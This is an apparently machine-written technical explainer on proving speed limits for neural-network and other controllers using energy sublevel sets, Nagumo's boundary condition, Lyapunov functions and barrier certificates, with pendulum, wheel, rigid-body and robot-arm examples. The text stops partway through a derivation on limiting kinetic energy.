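# Guaranteeing speed limits for learned controllers with energy level sets

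## Speed limits, energy and sets a system cannot leave

Control engineers use energy level sets to guarantee that a machine never exceeds a maximum speed. They assign a number to every state the machine can be in, most simply its mechanical energy, and choose a level low enough that every state over the speed limit lies above it. If they can prove that the number never rises above this level when the machine starts below it, the machine never goes too fast, and they don't have to predict where it will be at any particular moment.

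The mathematics predates learned controllers. Its central theorem dates from 1942, and the energy functions it uses are older. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that neural-network controllers have become increasingly common in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power system regulation, and argue that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. An energy argument suits such controllers because it requires knowing only how a command affects the energy, not why the network picks it.

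### A pendulum with a motor

A motor-driven pendulum is a rigid arm that hangs from a pivot, with a weight at its free end and a motor at the pivot. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with this machine partly because most robot arms with several links behave like many pendulums coupled together.

The pendulum's *state* consists of two numbers, the angle $\theta$ from the hanging position and the angular velocity $\omega$. In general a state is whatever set of numbers fixes how a system will move next. The angle alone would not do, since a photograph of the arm cannot show whether it is rising or falling. With both numbers and the motor's torque $u$, the equation of motion settles the rest:

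$$ml^2\dot\omega = u - b\omega - mgl\sin\theta$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length of the arm, $g$ the strength of gravity, $b$ the friction coefficient and $\dot\omega$ the angular acceleration.

A *controller* is a rule that sets the torque based on the state. The pendulum and its controller form the *closed loop*. Once the rule replaces $u$ in the equation, the present state determines all future states. Any speed guarantee applies to the closed loop, because the same pendulum can be safe under one controller and dangerous under another.

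In a *learned controller*, the parameters of the rule come from training rather than a designer's formula. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies the usual kind, a neural network that maps the state to an action and is trained by trial and error to collect reward. A standard practice task is the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, a simulation in which the controller has to swing an arm upright. The reward at each step is minus the sum of the squared angle from upright, 0.1 times the squared angular velocity and 0.001 times the squared torque. This penalizes speed but doesn't forbid it, so a fast swing may still earn more total reward if it gets the arm upright sooner.

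### Why a limit on the torque does not limit the speed

The Farama Foundation lists a torque range of −2 to 2 newton metres and an angular velocity range of −8 to 8 radians per second for its pendulum. On a physical pendulum, the motor's electronics could enforce the torque range, but nothing in the machine enforces the velocity range.

Torque affects acceleration, and speed is acceleration accumulated over time, so a small torque that acts for long enough in the right direction produces a large speed. Tedrake describes how a motor too weak to lift the arm directly can still get it upright by adding energy over several swings. Once the arm is turning right over the top, gravity does no net work over a full turn, and a steady torque $u$ adds $2\pi u$ of energy per turn. Without friction, the speed then grows without bound, however small the torque.

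Gravity can also speed up the arm without the motor, since an arm near the top falls and accelerates even when the command is zero. For the same reason, braking only once the arm reaches the speed limit can be too late. When the arm is horizontal and falling, gravity exerts a torque of $mgl$ on it, and if friction is slight, a motor whose maximum torque is below $mgl$ cannot stop the speed from rising. A useful safety condition must therefore account for the speed the arm is about to gain as well as its current speed.

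### Energy

*Kinetic energy* is the energy of motion, here $\tfrac12 ml^2\omega^2$. *Potential energy* is the energy stored in the height of the weight, $mgl(1-\cos\theta)$ if the hanging position counts as zero. The *total energy* $E$ is their sum. An arm at rest near the top has no speed but a lot of potential energy, all of which can become kinetic energy as the arm swings down.

Differentiating $E$ and putting in the equation of motion gives

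$$\dot E = u\omega - b\omega^2$$

The gravity terms cancel because gravity only converts between potential and kinetic energy. That leaves the motor, which adds energy when it pushes with the motion and removes energy when it pushes against it, and friction, which only removes energy. Speed can therefore rise without a motor command, but total energy can rise only if the motor adds it. This makes total energy much easier than speed to keep below a limit.

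For more complicated machines, the physical energy may be a poor choice or hard to write down. The arguments below work for any *energy function*, a function that gives each state a number and plays the same role as the physical energy.

### The three-part argument

The *unsafe set* contains the states that break the requirement. For a speed limit on the pendulum, these are all the states with $|\omega|$ above the limit, whatever the angle. The *sublevel set* for a level $c$ contains all the states with energy at most $c$. A set is *invariant* if every solution of the closed loop's equations of motion that starts in the set stays in it from then on (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020, *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*). Solutions that start outside the set may enter it or stay outside.

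To prove a system safe, as Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, explain, it is enough to find an invariant set that contains all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones. With a sublevel set in that role, the proof has three parts:

1. Every initial state lies inside the sublevel set.
2. The sublevel set holds no unsafe state. This is *containment*.
3. The closed loop cannot leave the sublevel set.

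Only the third part involves the controller. Containment depends on the energy function and the speed limit, so an engineer can check it before training a network. The first two parts place opposing demands on the level. A higher level admits more initial states, but the level cannot exceed the lowest energy of any over-speed state.

An unpowered pendulum with some friction illustrates the argument. On a plot of angular velocity against angle, the unsafe set is two horizontal bands, one above the upper speed limit and one below the lower. For a low level, the sublevel set is an oval around the state where the pendulum hangs at rest. Raising the level makes the oval grow until it touches the bands directly above and below this resting state, where all the energy is kinetic. Any level up to that point satisfies containment. Friction only removes energy, so a pendulum that starts in the oval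 stays in it and never breaks the speed limit.

The oval excludes some states that look harmless, such as an arm that is high up and barely moving. Without friction, this is correct, because every pendulum outside the largest safe oval will exceed the speed limit the next time it passes the bottom, unless it is balanced exactly upright or creeping up to that balance. With friction, some of those arms would lose enough energy on the way down to stay within the limit, but the method still excludes them, so failing the test does not show that a state is dangerous.

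### The boundary condition

The third part of the argument seems to require following every trajectory forever. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that it does not. A continuous path has to cross the boundary of a set in order to leave it, so the boundary is the only place that needs checking. *Nagumo's condition* is that at every point of the boundary, the motion points into the set or along its edge, and never outward. In the version that Ghorbal and Sogokon give for sublevel sets, the closed loop never leaves $E \le c$ exactly when

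$$\dot E \le 0 \quad \text{at every state where } E = c.$$

Below the level the energy may rise and fall as it likes.

This version requires that the set include its boundary, that each state have only one possible future, and that the gradient of the energy function (its slope in each direction) not vanish anywhere on the boundary. The theorem fails without the last condition. Suppose a point moves steadily to the right along a line, and the set is the left half of the line, described by $x^3 \le 0$. At the edge, $x=0$, the rate of change of $x^3$ is zero, so the theorem's inequality holds, but the point still leaves the set. For the pendulum's energy, the gradient vanishes only at the two rest positions, hanging and upright, so the level that passes through the upright position needs care.

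Nagumo's own theorem for sets of this form, translated into English by Menner and Lavretsky in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024), requires the function to be strictly decreasing at the boundary, not just non-increasing. The difference matters in practice because motion exactly along the boundary leaves no margin. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) gives an example of a set that stops being invariant under an arbitrarily small disturbance, and reserves the term *strictly* invariant for sets that tolerate some small disturbance at every starting state. A frictionless pendulum moving along the boundary has constant energy, so the slightest push in its direction of motion takes it out of the set. Friction does not entirely prevent this, because the pendulum's speed is zero at the top of each swing, where friction removes no energy,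 and a tiny push just afterwards can add energy faster than friction removes it.

Nagumo's condition also assumes continuous motion. Many models of digital controllers advance in steps, and a step can jump from inside the set to outside without landing on the boundary. For such systems, Li and colleagues require that, from every state in the sublevel set, the next step lowers the energy and keeps the state within the region under study.

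### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Two kinds of function can carry the third part of the argument, and they differ in how much they demand. A *Lyapunov function* is an energy function that decreases along every trajectory in a region. It is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, so a system whose energy keeps falling has to end up at the target. Tedrake points out a consequence that matters more here: every sublevel set of a Lyapunov function, within the region where it decreases, is invariant. (Strictly, it is enough for this that the function never increases, which is all that the energy of the damped pendulum manages at the top of its swing.)

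*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) calls the Lyapunov conditions overly strong for safety, because they make every level impassable when only one has to be. In the swing-up task, the controller must add energy to lift the arm from hanging to upright, so the total energy cannot be a Lyapunov function for that closed loop. Tedrake gives a simple swing-up controller, $u = -k\omega(E - E_d)$, where $k$ is a positive constant and $E_d$ is the energy of the arm at rest upright. Without friction, this gives $\dot E = -k\omega^2(E - E_d)$, so the energy rises when it is below $E_d$ and falls when it is above. The pendulum can therefore cross outward through any level between hanging and upright, but not through any level above $E_d$. If one of those higher levels also satisfies containment, the speed limit is safe.

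A *barrier certificate* needs only that one level. In the form that Ames and colleagues give, it is a function $B$ that is at most zero on every initial state, above zero on every unsafe state, and never increasing along the motion, so no trajectory can cross from the initial states to the unsafe ones. Setting $B = E - c$ turns these conditions into the three parts of the energy argument. The original definition requires that $B$ never increase anywhere, but under the conditions of Nagumo's theorem it is enough to check the states where $B = 0$. The swing-up controller passes because of this weaker requirement. Researchers introduced barrier certificates in the 2000s to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switching, and according to Ames and colleagues, those researchers seem to have rediscovered Nagumo's theorem in the process.

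Dawson and colleagues note that every Lyapunov function supplies a family of barrier functions, one for each of its sublevel sets. The reverse does not hold, because a barrier certificate can show that the arm never goes too fast without showing that it ever settles. An arm that swings back and forth forever within the speed limit would satisfy the certificate.

### Proof over all states and tests on samples

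An engineer could instead run the closed loop many times and watch the speed. A single run that exceeds the limit proves that the limit does not hold, since Mandal and colleagues define a violation of a safety property as a finite trajectory that ends in a bad state. Runs that stay within the limit are much weaker evidence, because each covers one starting state for a limited time and infinitely many starting states remain untested. Solving the equations does not avoid this problem, because even the damped pendulum has no practical formula for its angle as a function of time.

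The energy argument does not require computing trajectories. For the unpowered pendulum, $\dot E = -b\omega^2 \le 0$ holds at every state, so energy never increases along any trajectory. The third part is harder with a learned controller, because $u$ is the output of a neural network and the sign of $u\omega - b\omega^2$ is not clear from the formula. Checking the inequality at sampled states, even a large number of them, has the same weakness as testing. Mandal and colleagues make this criticism of methods that learn an energy function from data without verifying it. Users of these methods expect violations to become rarer with more data, but the methods cannot rigorously guarantee that none remain. That guarantee requires a neural-network verifier, a program that proves or refutes an inequality about a network for every input in a region.

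Such a proof covers every state in the region, but only for the system the equations describe. A few runs on the physical arm can still reveal a sensor delay or a loose joint missing from the equations.

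## Choosing the energy level from the speed limit

The over-speed state with the least energy sets the highest level that containment allows. For an energy function $E$ and an unsafe set $U$, the *critical level* is

$$c^* = \inf_{x \in U} E(x),$$

the lowest energy that unsafe states have or come arbitrarily close to. Every level below $c^*$ satisfies containment, and every level above it fails, because some over-speed state then lies inside the sublevel set. Finding the level is therefore a minimization problem.

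The level can equal $c^*$ only if no unsafe state has exactly that energy. For mechanical energy, this holds if the machine may run at the speed limit but not above it, because any state over the limit can lose a little speed, and so a little energy, and still be over the limit. If the limit itself is forbidden, the level must be strictly lower. A learned function may also reach its minimum over the unsafe set at a point inside that set, and then the level must be strictly lower in either case. A level slightly below $c^*$ is always sufficient and gives up very little.

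The initial states set a lower bound on the level. If the most energetic of them has energy $c_0$, the level must satisfy $c_0 \le c \le c^*$. When $c_0$ exceeds $c^*$, no level works, and the engineer has to start the machine from fewer states, relax the speed limit or change the energy function. Computing $c_0$ means maximizing the energy over the initial states, which is easy when they form an ellipsoid and the energy function is quadratic. *An Efficient Method to Verify the Inclusion of Ellipsoids* (Calbert, Egidio and Jungers, 2022) gives a bisection method that decides whether one ellipsoid contains another, and extends it to find the smallest quadratic sublevel set around given ellipsoids.

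### A pendulum limited to 4 radians per second

Suppose the motor-driven pendulum has $m = 1$ kg and $l = 1$ m, with $g = 9.81$ m/s², and must not exceed 4 rad/s. Its total energy in joules is

$$E = \tfrac12\omega^2 + 9.81(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The convex search in *Finding Lyapunov function and region of attraction using convex optimization* gives the same expression. A state above the speed limit has more than $\tfrac12 \cdot 4^2 = 8$ J of kinetic energy and at least zero potential energy. Both terms are lowest when the arm passes the bottom just above the limit, so $c^* = 8$ J.

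This level also limits the angle. An arm at rest with 8 J satisfies $9.81(1-\cos\theta) = 8$, which gives a maximum angle of about 79 degrees for any state in the set. The permitted speed falls as the arm rises, from 4 rad/s at the bottom to about 2.5 rad/s at 60 degrees. An arm released from rest in the horizontal position starts with 9.81 J, so no level that guarantees the speed limit can include it. Excluding it is justified in this case, since without friction or a motor the arm would pass the bottom at 4.4 rad/s.

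The 8 J set excludes the upright position. An arm at rest at the top has 19.62 J, and any sublevel set that includes this state also includes an arm passing the bottom at 6.26 rad/s. A motor that can supply a little over 9.81 N m could lift the arm to the top at a steady 0.1 rad/s. The lift would take about half a minute and stay well below the speed limit, but the arm would leave the 8 J set at 79 degrees. This happens because the energy function includes the potential energy that would become speed if the arm fell, even when a motor is holding the arm up.

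How much this matters depends on the motor. With the 2 N m torque limit in the Farama Foundation's simulation, this pendulum could not make the slow lift and would have to swing up. Since the motor adds at most 2 J per radian, the pendulum would have to pass the bottom at more than 5 rad/s on the final swing. No controller could then reach upright within the speed limit, so forbidding the attempt would not rule out any safe way to get there.

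For a fixed closed loop, such losses can be measured exactly against the largest invariant subset of the allowed region. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves that this subset exists and contains the invariant set of any other certificate. For a controller that performs the slow lift, it includes every state along the way. No sublevel set of the total energy can include all these states and still satisfy containment, so certifying them all requires a different function.

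One candidate counts only part of the potential energy:

$$V = \tfrac12\omega^2 + 0.4 \cdot 9.81(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The over-speed state with the lowest value is still at the bottom, so the critical level is still 8. But an arm at rest upright now has a value of only 7.85, and the whole slow lift fits inside the set.

Invariance is harder to prove for the new set. Gravity cancels from the rate of change of the total energy, but 60 percent of it remains in the rate of change of $V$. When the arm is horizontal, falling and on the boundary of the new set, the motor has to brake with almost 5.9 N m, less whatever friction contributes, to keep $V$ from rising. A motor strong enough for the slow lift can supply this torque, but the proof must also show that the controller commands it. The 8 J set needs no such braking, because the arm stays in it with the motor switched off. In the larger set,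 if the power fails with the arm near the top and friction is slight, the arm falls and passes the bottom at over 6 rad/s.

### Bodies with unequal inertia

A wheel on a fixed axle, balanced so that gravity has no effect, is the ideal case. Its energy is $\tfrac12 J\omega^2$, where the moment of inertia $J$ measures how hard it is to spin up, and the level $\tfrac12 J\omega_{\max}^2$ reproduces the speed limit exactly. A body that can turn freely in space, such as a satellite, has an angular velocity vector $\omega$ with three components and an inertia matrix $J$. Its kinetic energy is

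$$E = \tfrac12\omega^\top J\omega.$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ are the moments of inertia about the body's three principal axes. Since $\omega^\top J\omega$ is never less than the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(J)$ times $|\omega|^2$, a body with energy at most $c$ satisfies

$$|\omega| \le \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda_{\min}(J)}}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the speed limit gives the critical level, $c^* = \tfrac12\lambda_{\min}(J)\,\omega_{\max}^2$. The bound is tight because a body spinning about the axis with the smallest moment of inertia reaches it. Letti, Zanella and colleagues (2025) use the same eigenvalue to relate energy to velocity in *Safety-Critical Control on Lie Groups Using Energy-Augmented Zeroing Control Barrier Functions*. As they also note, the kinetic energy of a rigid body does not depend on its position or orientation, so the same critical level applies at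 every attitude.

Potential energy does not affect the level here, but the energy set can still be much smaller than the speed limit requires. Let $J = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2, 4)$ kg m², again with a limit of 4 rad/s. The level is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 4^2 = 8$ J. This allows 4 rad/s about the axis of smallest inertia, 2.8 rad/s about the middle axis, and 2 rad/s, half the permitted speed, about the axis of largest inertia. In the space of angular velocities, the energy set is an ellipsoid that fills only 35 percent of the ball allowed by the speed limit.

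The obvious repair is to weight all axes equally and use $V = \tfrac12|\omega|^2$, whose sublevel set for the value 8 is the whole ball. This function fails to stay constant even when no torque acts. A freely tumbling body conserves its kinetic energy but not its speed of rotation, since it can shift motion from a heavy axis to a lighter one and turn faster. For the inertia above, the equations of rotation give

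$$\dot V = -\tfrac34\,\omega_1\omega_2\omega_3 + \omega^\top J^{-1}u,$$

where $u$ is the control torque. Whenever the product of the three components is negative, the first term pushes the body towards the speed limit, and the controller has to counteract it. With the plain energy this term vanishes, and only the torque remains to be checked. Letti and colleagues run into the same cost when they weight the energy by direction in space: the rate of change gains a term that does not depend on the command.

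A less obvious weighting avoids most of the loss. Free rotation also conserves the magnitude of the angular momentum $J\omega$, so it conserves any combination of $\omega^\top J\omega$ and $\omega^\top J^2\omega$. In the example, the function

$$V = \tfrac12\,\omega^\top\!\left(J - \tfrac15J^2\right)\omega$$

has the weights 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8. Its critical level is 6.4, and the resulting set permits the full 4 rad/s about the lightest and heaviest axes and 3.3 rad/s about the middle one. It fills 82 percent of the ball. The remaining cost is that $\dot V = \omega^\top(I - \tfrac15J)u$, with $I$ the identity matrix, so a torque that removes kinetic energy can still raise $V$. Showing that the controller brakes is no longer enough.

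### Arms whose inertia changes with posture

A robot arm is harder to swing when it is stretched out than when it is folded. Its kinetic energy is $\tfrac12 v^\top M(q)v$, where $q$ lists the joint angles, $v$ the joint velocities, and the inertia matrix $M(q)$ depends on the posture. Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas, in *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions*, handle this with a single number $\mu_1 > 0$ that bounds the eigenvalues of $M(q)$ from below in every posture. It follows that $\tfrac12\mu_1|v|^2 \le \tfrac12 v^\top M(q)v$, so a limit of $\omega_{\max}$ on the length of the joint velocity vector holds at the level

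$$c = \tfrac12\mu_1\,\omega_{\max}^2.$$

Underestimating $\mu_1$ only slows the arm down, but overestimating it breaks the guarantee. To also keep the arm inside a workspace, Shaw Cortez and colleagues let the permitted kinetic energy shrink to zero at the workspace's edge, an idea they take from *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020). They use the bound above to cap the permitted energy.

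The posture with the smallest moment of inertia thus sets the energy level for all the others. For example, a 1 kg weight slides along a light rod between 0.5 m and 1 m from the pivot, and the rod turns on a horizontal table. The moment of inertia ranges from 0.25 to 1 kg m². A speed limit of 4 rad/s gives a level of 2 J, which is the kinetic energy at that speed with the weight at 0.5 m. When the weight is at 1 m, the same level permits only 2 rad/s.

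When gravity matters, the engineer should minimize the sum of kinetic and potential energy over all postures. Minimizing the two terms separately and adding the results is also safe, but it may give a lower energy level than necessary, because the posture with the least inertia may not be the one with the least potential energy.

An arm with many joints can also use its energy on motion that has little to do with the danger. In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) show that if the joint velocities keep fixed proportions $w$, an energy budget $K$ lets them grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2K/(w^\top M w)}$, where every moving joint adds to the denominator. The researchers tested a seven-joint arm reaching towards a target. When they limited its total kinetic energy to 0.05 J, using the method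 from *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the arm's tip reached 0.14 m/s, against 0.61 m/s without a limit, although motion in the protected direction accounted for less than 0.01 J. When they applied the same limit only to motion in that direction, the tip reached 0.56 m/s.

### Quadratic energy functions

For a closed loop that is linear, or nearly linear around its target, engineers usually compute a quadratic Lyapunov function $V = x^\top P x$, where $x$ is the state measured from the target and $P$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. A speed limit on one component of $x$, or on a linear combination of components, has the form $|e^\top x| \le \omega_{\max}$ for some vector $e$. For the pendulum, $x = (\theta, \omega)$ and $e = (0, 1)$.

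The critical level is the smallest value of $x^\top P x$ on the plane $e^\top x = \omega_{\max}$. At the minimum, the gradient $2Px$ must be parallel to $e$, so $x$ is a multiple of $P^{-1}e$. Scaling this vector to reach the plane gives

$$x^* = \frac{\omega_{\max}}{e^\top P^{-1}e}\,P^{-1}e, \qquad c^* = \frac{\omega_{\max}^2}{e^\top P^{-1}e}.$$

The rigid-body result is the special case where $P = \tfrac12J$ and $e$ is a unit vector. The formula then gives the energy level for a limit on rotation speed about the axis $e$, and this level is lowest for the axis with the smallest moment of inertia.

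Ossareh and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, draw the limit as a strip between two parallel lines and the sublevel set as the largest ellipse of a given shape that fits inside it. They also allow several limits, with different upper and lower values. Since the ellipse is symmetric about the target, the tightest limit sets the level. The formula can also be understood from the ellipse's projection onto the velocity axis, which extends $\sqrt{c\,e^\top P^{-1}e}$ on either side of the target. *Vandermonde Trajectory Bounds for Linear Companion Systems* (2023) uses such projections for constraints that involve only part of the state.

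It is tempting to skip the inverse, set the angle to zero and read the level from the velocity entry of $P$. This is wrong whenever $P$ couples angle and velocity. Take

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a limit of 4 rad/s. With the angle at zero, $V$ reaches 16 at the limit. The formula gives $c^* = 4$, because the ellipse is tilted and first touches the limit at an angle of −1 radian. A level of 16 would admit velocities up to 8 rad/s, twice the limit.

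### Learned energy functions

When the energy function is a neural network, the critical level $c^*$ is defined the same way, but no formula gives its value. A computer can search for it by starting from many over-speed states and moving each one to lower its energy while keeping it over the limit. The energy of each state found this way is an upper bound on $c^*$, so the search approaches $c^*$ from above. This is dangerous because the chosen level will be too high if the search misses the over-speed state with the lowest energy.

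Choosing a safe level requires a lower bound on $V$ that holds for every state above the speed limit. A neural-network verifier can establish one by checking whether any state has $V(x) \le c$ and a speed above the limit. If it proves that no such state exists, $c$ and every lower level are safe. If it finds one, every level at or above that state's energy is unsafe. Bisection then narrows down the critical level, halving the remaining interval with each conclusive check. If a check is inconclusive, the engineer has to treat that level as unproved and settle for a lower one.

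*Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar, 2026) uses a search of this kind for controllers that steer the orientation or position of a body. A state counts as failing if the energy does not decrease at the next step or if that step leaves the region under study. The search does not check a speed limit, but over-speed states could also be counted as failing without changing the method. The program samples the region and places the level just below the lowest energy of any failing state. It then searches below that level for more failures by gradient ascent and lowers the level again if it finds any. It stops after a round without failures, or after 50 rounds.

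Tariq and colleagues state that an empty round is not a proof. For rotation in a plane, the simplest of their four settings, they verified all 11 closed loops with interval arithmetic, which bounds a function over whole boxes of states. They had to lower the level for one of these loops by about one part in a million. In the other settings, the evidence comes from sampling and search. They also drew a million fresh states for each of the 94 closed loops, and in 93 of them no state inside the chosen set failed.

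Mechanical energy rises steadily with speed, but a network's value may fall again far above the speed limit, leaving a separate region of unsafe states in the sublevel set. Checking only the states at the limit would miss this region. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) rules out such regions by building a network whose value increases along every straight line out from the target. A line from the target to a state above the speed limit first crosses the limit at a lower value, so the minimization needs to cover only the states at the limit. For other networks, the minimization has to cover the whole unsafe part of the region where the function is meant to apply, and the sublevel set must not reach that region's outer edge.

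Meng and Liu (2025), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, instead build the unsafe set into the function. They train a network to solve a differential equation whose exact solution equals 1 at every unsafe state and is below 1 at every state from which the system settles at its target without becoming unsafe. The critical level is known in advance for the exact solution, but the network only approximates that solution, so a solver has to find the largest level it can verify. In their examples, an oscillator and a model of two linked power generators, the verified sets were larger than the best ones obtained with a quadratic function, but a thin layer near the edge of the safe region remained unverified. The method assumes a bounded safe region, so a designer using it for a speed limit would also have to bound the other state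 variables.

Doubling the energy function doubles its critical level but leaves the set unchanged, so a higher level does not by itself mean a larger set. Methods that enlarge the set therefore change the function's shape. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, an early example, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) simulated trajectories from states just outside the current set and retrained the network to include the states that turned out to be safe. Wang and colleagues fit a square inside the sublevel set and adjust the network so that the square grows.

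A learned function's advantage over a quadratic one varies. Tariq and colleagues studied 39 trained controllers without actuator faults, and for 31 of them the learned function and two quadratic functions all covered the entire region. They then selected 55 closed loops with faulty actuators for which the quadratic functions fell short. In those loops, the learned function recovered a median of 99.9 percent of a reference set computed by long simulation, while the quadratic functions recovered about 59 percent.

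## Proving that the energy stays below the level

A level that satisfies containment guarantees the speed limit only if the closed loop's energy cannot rise above it. That depends on how fast the motor adds energy and how fast friction removes it.

### The power balance

The pendulum's total energy changes at the rate $u\omega - b\omega^2$, the power the motor injects minus the power friction removes. Machines with many joints obey the same balance, as Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, show:

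$$\dot E = \dot q^\top u - \dot q^\top D\,\dot q$$

Here $\dot q$ is the vector of joint velocities, $u$ is the vector of motor torques, and the matrix $D$ describes friction. The friction power $\dot q^\top D\,\dot q$ is never negative. Spring forces and the forces that moving links exert on each other cancel out of the sum, as gravity does.

*Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* notes that the energy condition does not involve Coriolis forces, which couple the motion of one joint to the others. This leaves an engineer with less to model, since these forces take some work to compute for a robot arm.

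### A wheel that friction keeps below the limit

A balanced wheel with friction is the simplest machine for which the whole proof goes through. Its equation of motion is

$$J\dot\omega = u - b\omega, \qquad |u| \le u_{\max},$$

and its energy changes at the rate $\dot E = \omega(u - b\omega)$. Only two states have exactly the critical energy $\tfrac12 J\omega_{\max}^2$, $\omega = \omega_{\max}$ and $\omega = -\omega_{\max}$, and at both of them

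$$\dot E \le \omega_{\max}\,(u_{\max} - b\,\omega_{\max}).$$

If $u_{\max} \le b\,\omega_{\max}$, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the wheel cannot leave the set. The argument depends on the controller only through its torque limit, so the speed limit holds for every controller, including an untrained network or one that outputs random numbers. It also holds for controllers that switch abruptly, which Nagumo's theorem does not cover, because friction balances the motor's full torque at the speed $u_{\max}/b$, and the wheel can approach that speed from below but never pass it.

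With $b = 0.2$ N m s and a limit of 4 rad/s, the largest motor that is safe under every controller delivers 0.8 N m. A 2 N m motor could drive the same wheel to 10 rad/s, so safety now depends on the controller, but only on its torque at the two speed limits. At 4 rad/s the torque must not exceed 0.8 N m, and at −4 rad/s it must not fall below −0.8 N m. If the controller is a neural network whose only input is the speed, an engineer can check this by evaluating the network twice. If the network also receives a target speed or a camera image, both inequalities must hold for every value of those inputs.

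The guarantee depends on an accurate value of $b$. If better lubrication halves the friction, the 0.8 N m motor can reach 8 rad/s.

### The boundary and the rest of the set

If the controller of the 0.8 N m wheel constantly applies full torque from rest, the energy always rises. This closed loop therefore fails the Lyapunov condition, as the pendulum's swing-up does, even though the wheel never exceeds 4 rad/s. It does satisfy Nagumo's condition. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, so every controller that keeps the set invariant satisfies it.

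Between these two conditions lies a third, which Li and colleagues use for barrier functions. In terms of energy, it requires

$$\dot E \le \alpha\,(c - E)$$

at every state in the set, for some constant $\alpha > 0$. At the boundary this is Nagumo's condition. Further down it allows the energy to rise, but more slowly the closer it gets to the level. For the wheel with $u_{\max} = b\,\omega_{\max}$, every controller satisfies it with $\alpha = b/J$. The energy rises at most at the rate $b|\omega|(\omega_{\max} - |\omega|)$, the permitted rate is $\tfrac12 b(\omega_{\max} - |\omega|)(\omega_{\max} + |\omega|)$, and the permitted rate is never the smaller of the two because $2|\omega| \le \omega_{\max} + |\omega|$.

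There are two reasons to require more than the boundary condition. First, a program that checks boxes of states cannot isolate a curve exactly, so it has to prove the inequality in some layer around the boundary anyway. Second, if the inequality also holds above the level, where $c - E$ is negative, the energy must fall there, so a state that a disturbance has pushed out of the set returns towards it. However, the stronger condition also restricts what the controller may do deep inside the set. Shaw Cortez and colleagues object to this restriction and impose their energy condition only at the boundary and outside it, so that the original controller can act unchanged at lower energies.

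Engineers usually verify a learned energy function only inside a box of states. If the sublevel set reaches the edge of the box, the energy condition does not stop the state from leaving there. Li and colleagues therefore also check that the motion points inward wherever the set meets the edge. This check is essential for a robot arm with a limit on kinetic energy alone, because a joint can leave the verified range of angles at a speed far below the limit.

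### The pendulum's turning points

The wheel's proof works because the wheel spins at full speed in every state on its boundary, and friction is strongest at that speed. The pendulum's 8 J boundary also contains slow states, since the speed along it falls from 4 rad/s at the bottom of the swing to zero at about 79 degrees.

Near the turning point, the motor's power shrinks in proportion to the speed, but the friction power shrinks in proportion to the square of the speed. With $b = 0.2$ again and the arm rising at 0.1 rad/s with exactly 8 J, friction removes 0.002 W. A torque of 0.05 N m in the direction of motion adds 0.005 W, so the energy rises above the level. Any smaller torque in that direction also adds more power than friction removes once the arm is slow enough, so no torque limit above zero makes the total-energy set invariant for every controller.

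The condition is also hard for an individual controller to meet. On the boundary, the controller can apply almost no torque to the right while the arm is still rising slowly to the right, and almost none to the left when the arm has just started to fall back. A continuous controller can satisfy both limits only if its torque is exactly zero at the turning point. A trained network will almost never output exactly zero there unless its designer builds this in, for example by scaling the output down to zero as the energy approaches the level.

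The physical breach is tiny. If the network holds a torque of 0.1 N m near the turning point, an arm that arrives with just under 8 J gains less than a thousandth of a joule above the level, and friction removes far more than that on the way down. The proof fails although this push does not threaten the speed limit. That points to a fault in the energy function, and a small correction repairs it. For the pendulum with $m = 1$ kg and $l = 1$ m, take

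$$V = E + 0.05\,\omega\sin\theta.$$

The extra term lowers the critical level by only 0.002 J. At a turning point, where $\omega = 0$, the new function changes at the rate

$$\dot V = 0.05\,\sin\theta\,(u - 9.81\sin\theta),$$

which is negative unless the motor is strong enough to hold the arm up. The extra term registers that gravity is already pulling the arm back, which the total energy ignores. Elsewhere on the boundary, friction does most of the work. Evaluating $\dot V$ around the whole boundary shows that it stays negative for every torque up to 0.5 N m in either direction. A pendulum with a motor this weak therefore respects the 4 rad/s limit under every controller, provided it starts inside the set. The comparable figure for the wheel was 0.8 N m. The pendulum's is lower because the arm spends part of each swing moving slowly, where friction removes little.

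### Limiting kinetic energy alone

Another way to avoid the turning points is to bound only the kinetic energy. The set of states with kinetic energy of at most 8 J contains every angle at every speed up to 4 rad/s, so it excludes nothing that the speed limit allows. It includes the slow lift to the upright position, which the total-energy set forbids. No state on its boundary is at rest. Zanella and colleagues use this fact for robot arms. At the limit, the kinetic energy is positive, so some joint is moving and the motors can remove energy by pushing against the motion.

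The motor now has to do so, because gravity no longer cancels. The kinetic energy $K$ of the pendulum changes at the rate

$$\dot K = \omega\,(u - b\omega - 9.81\sin\theta).$$

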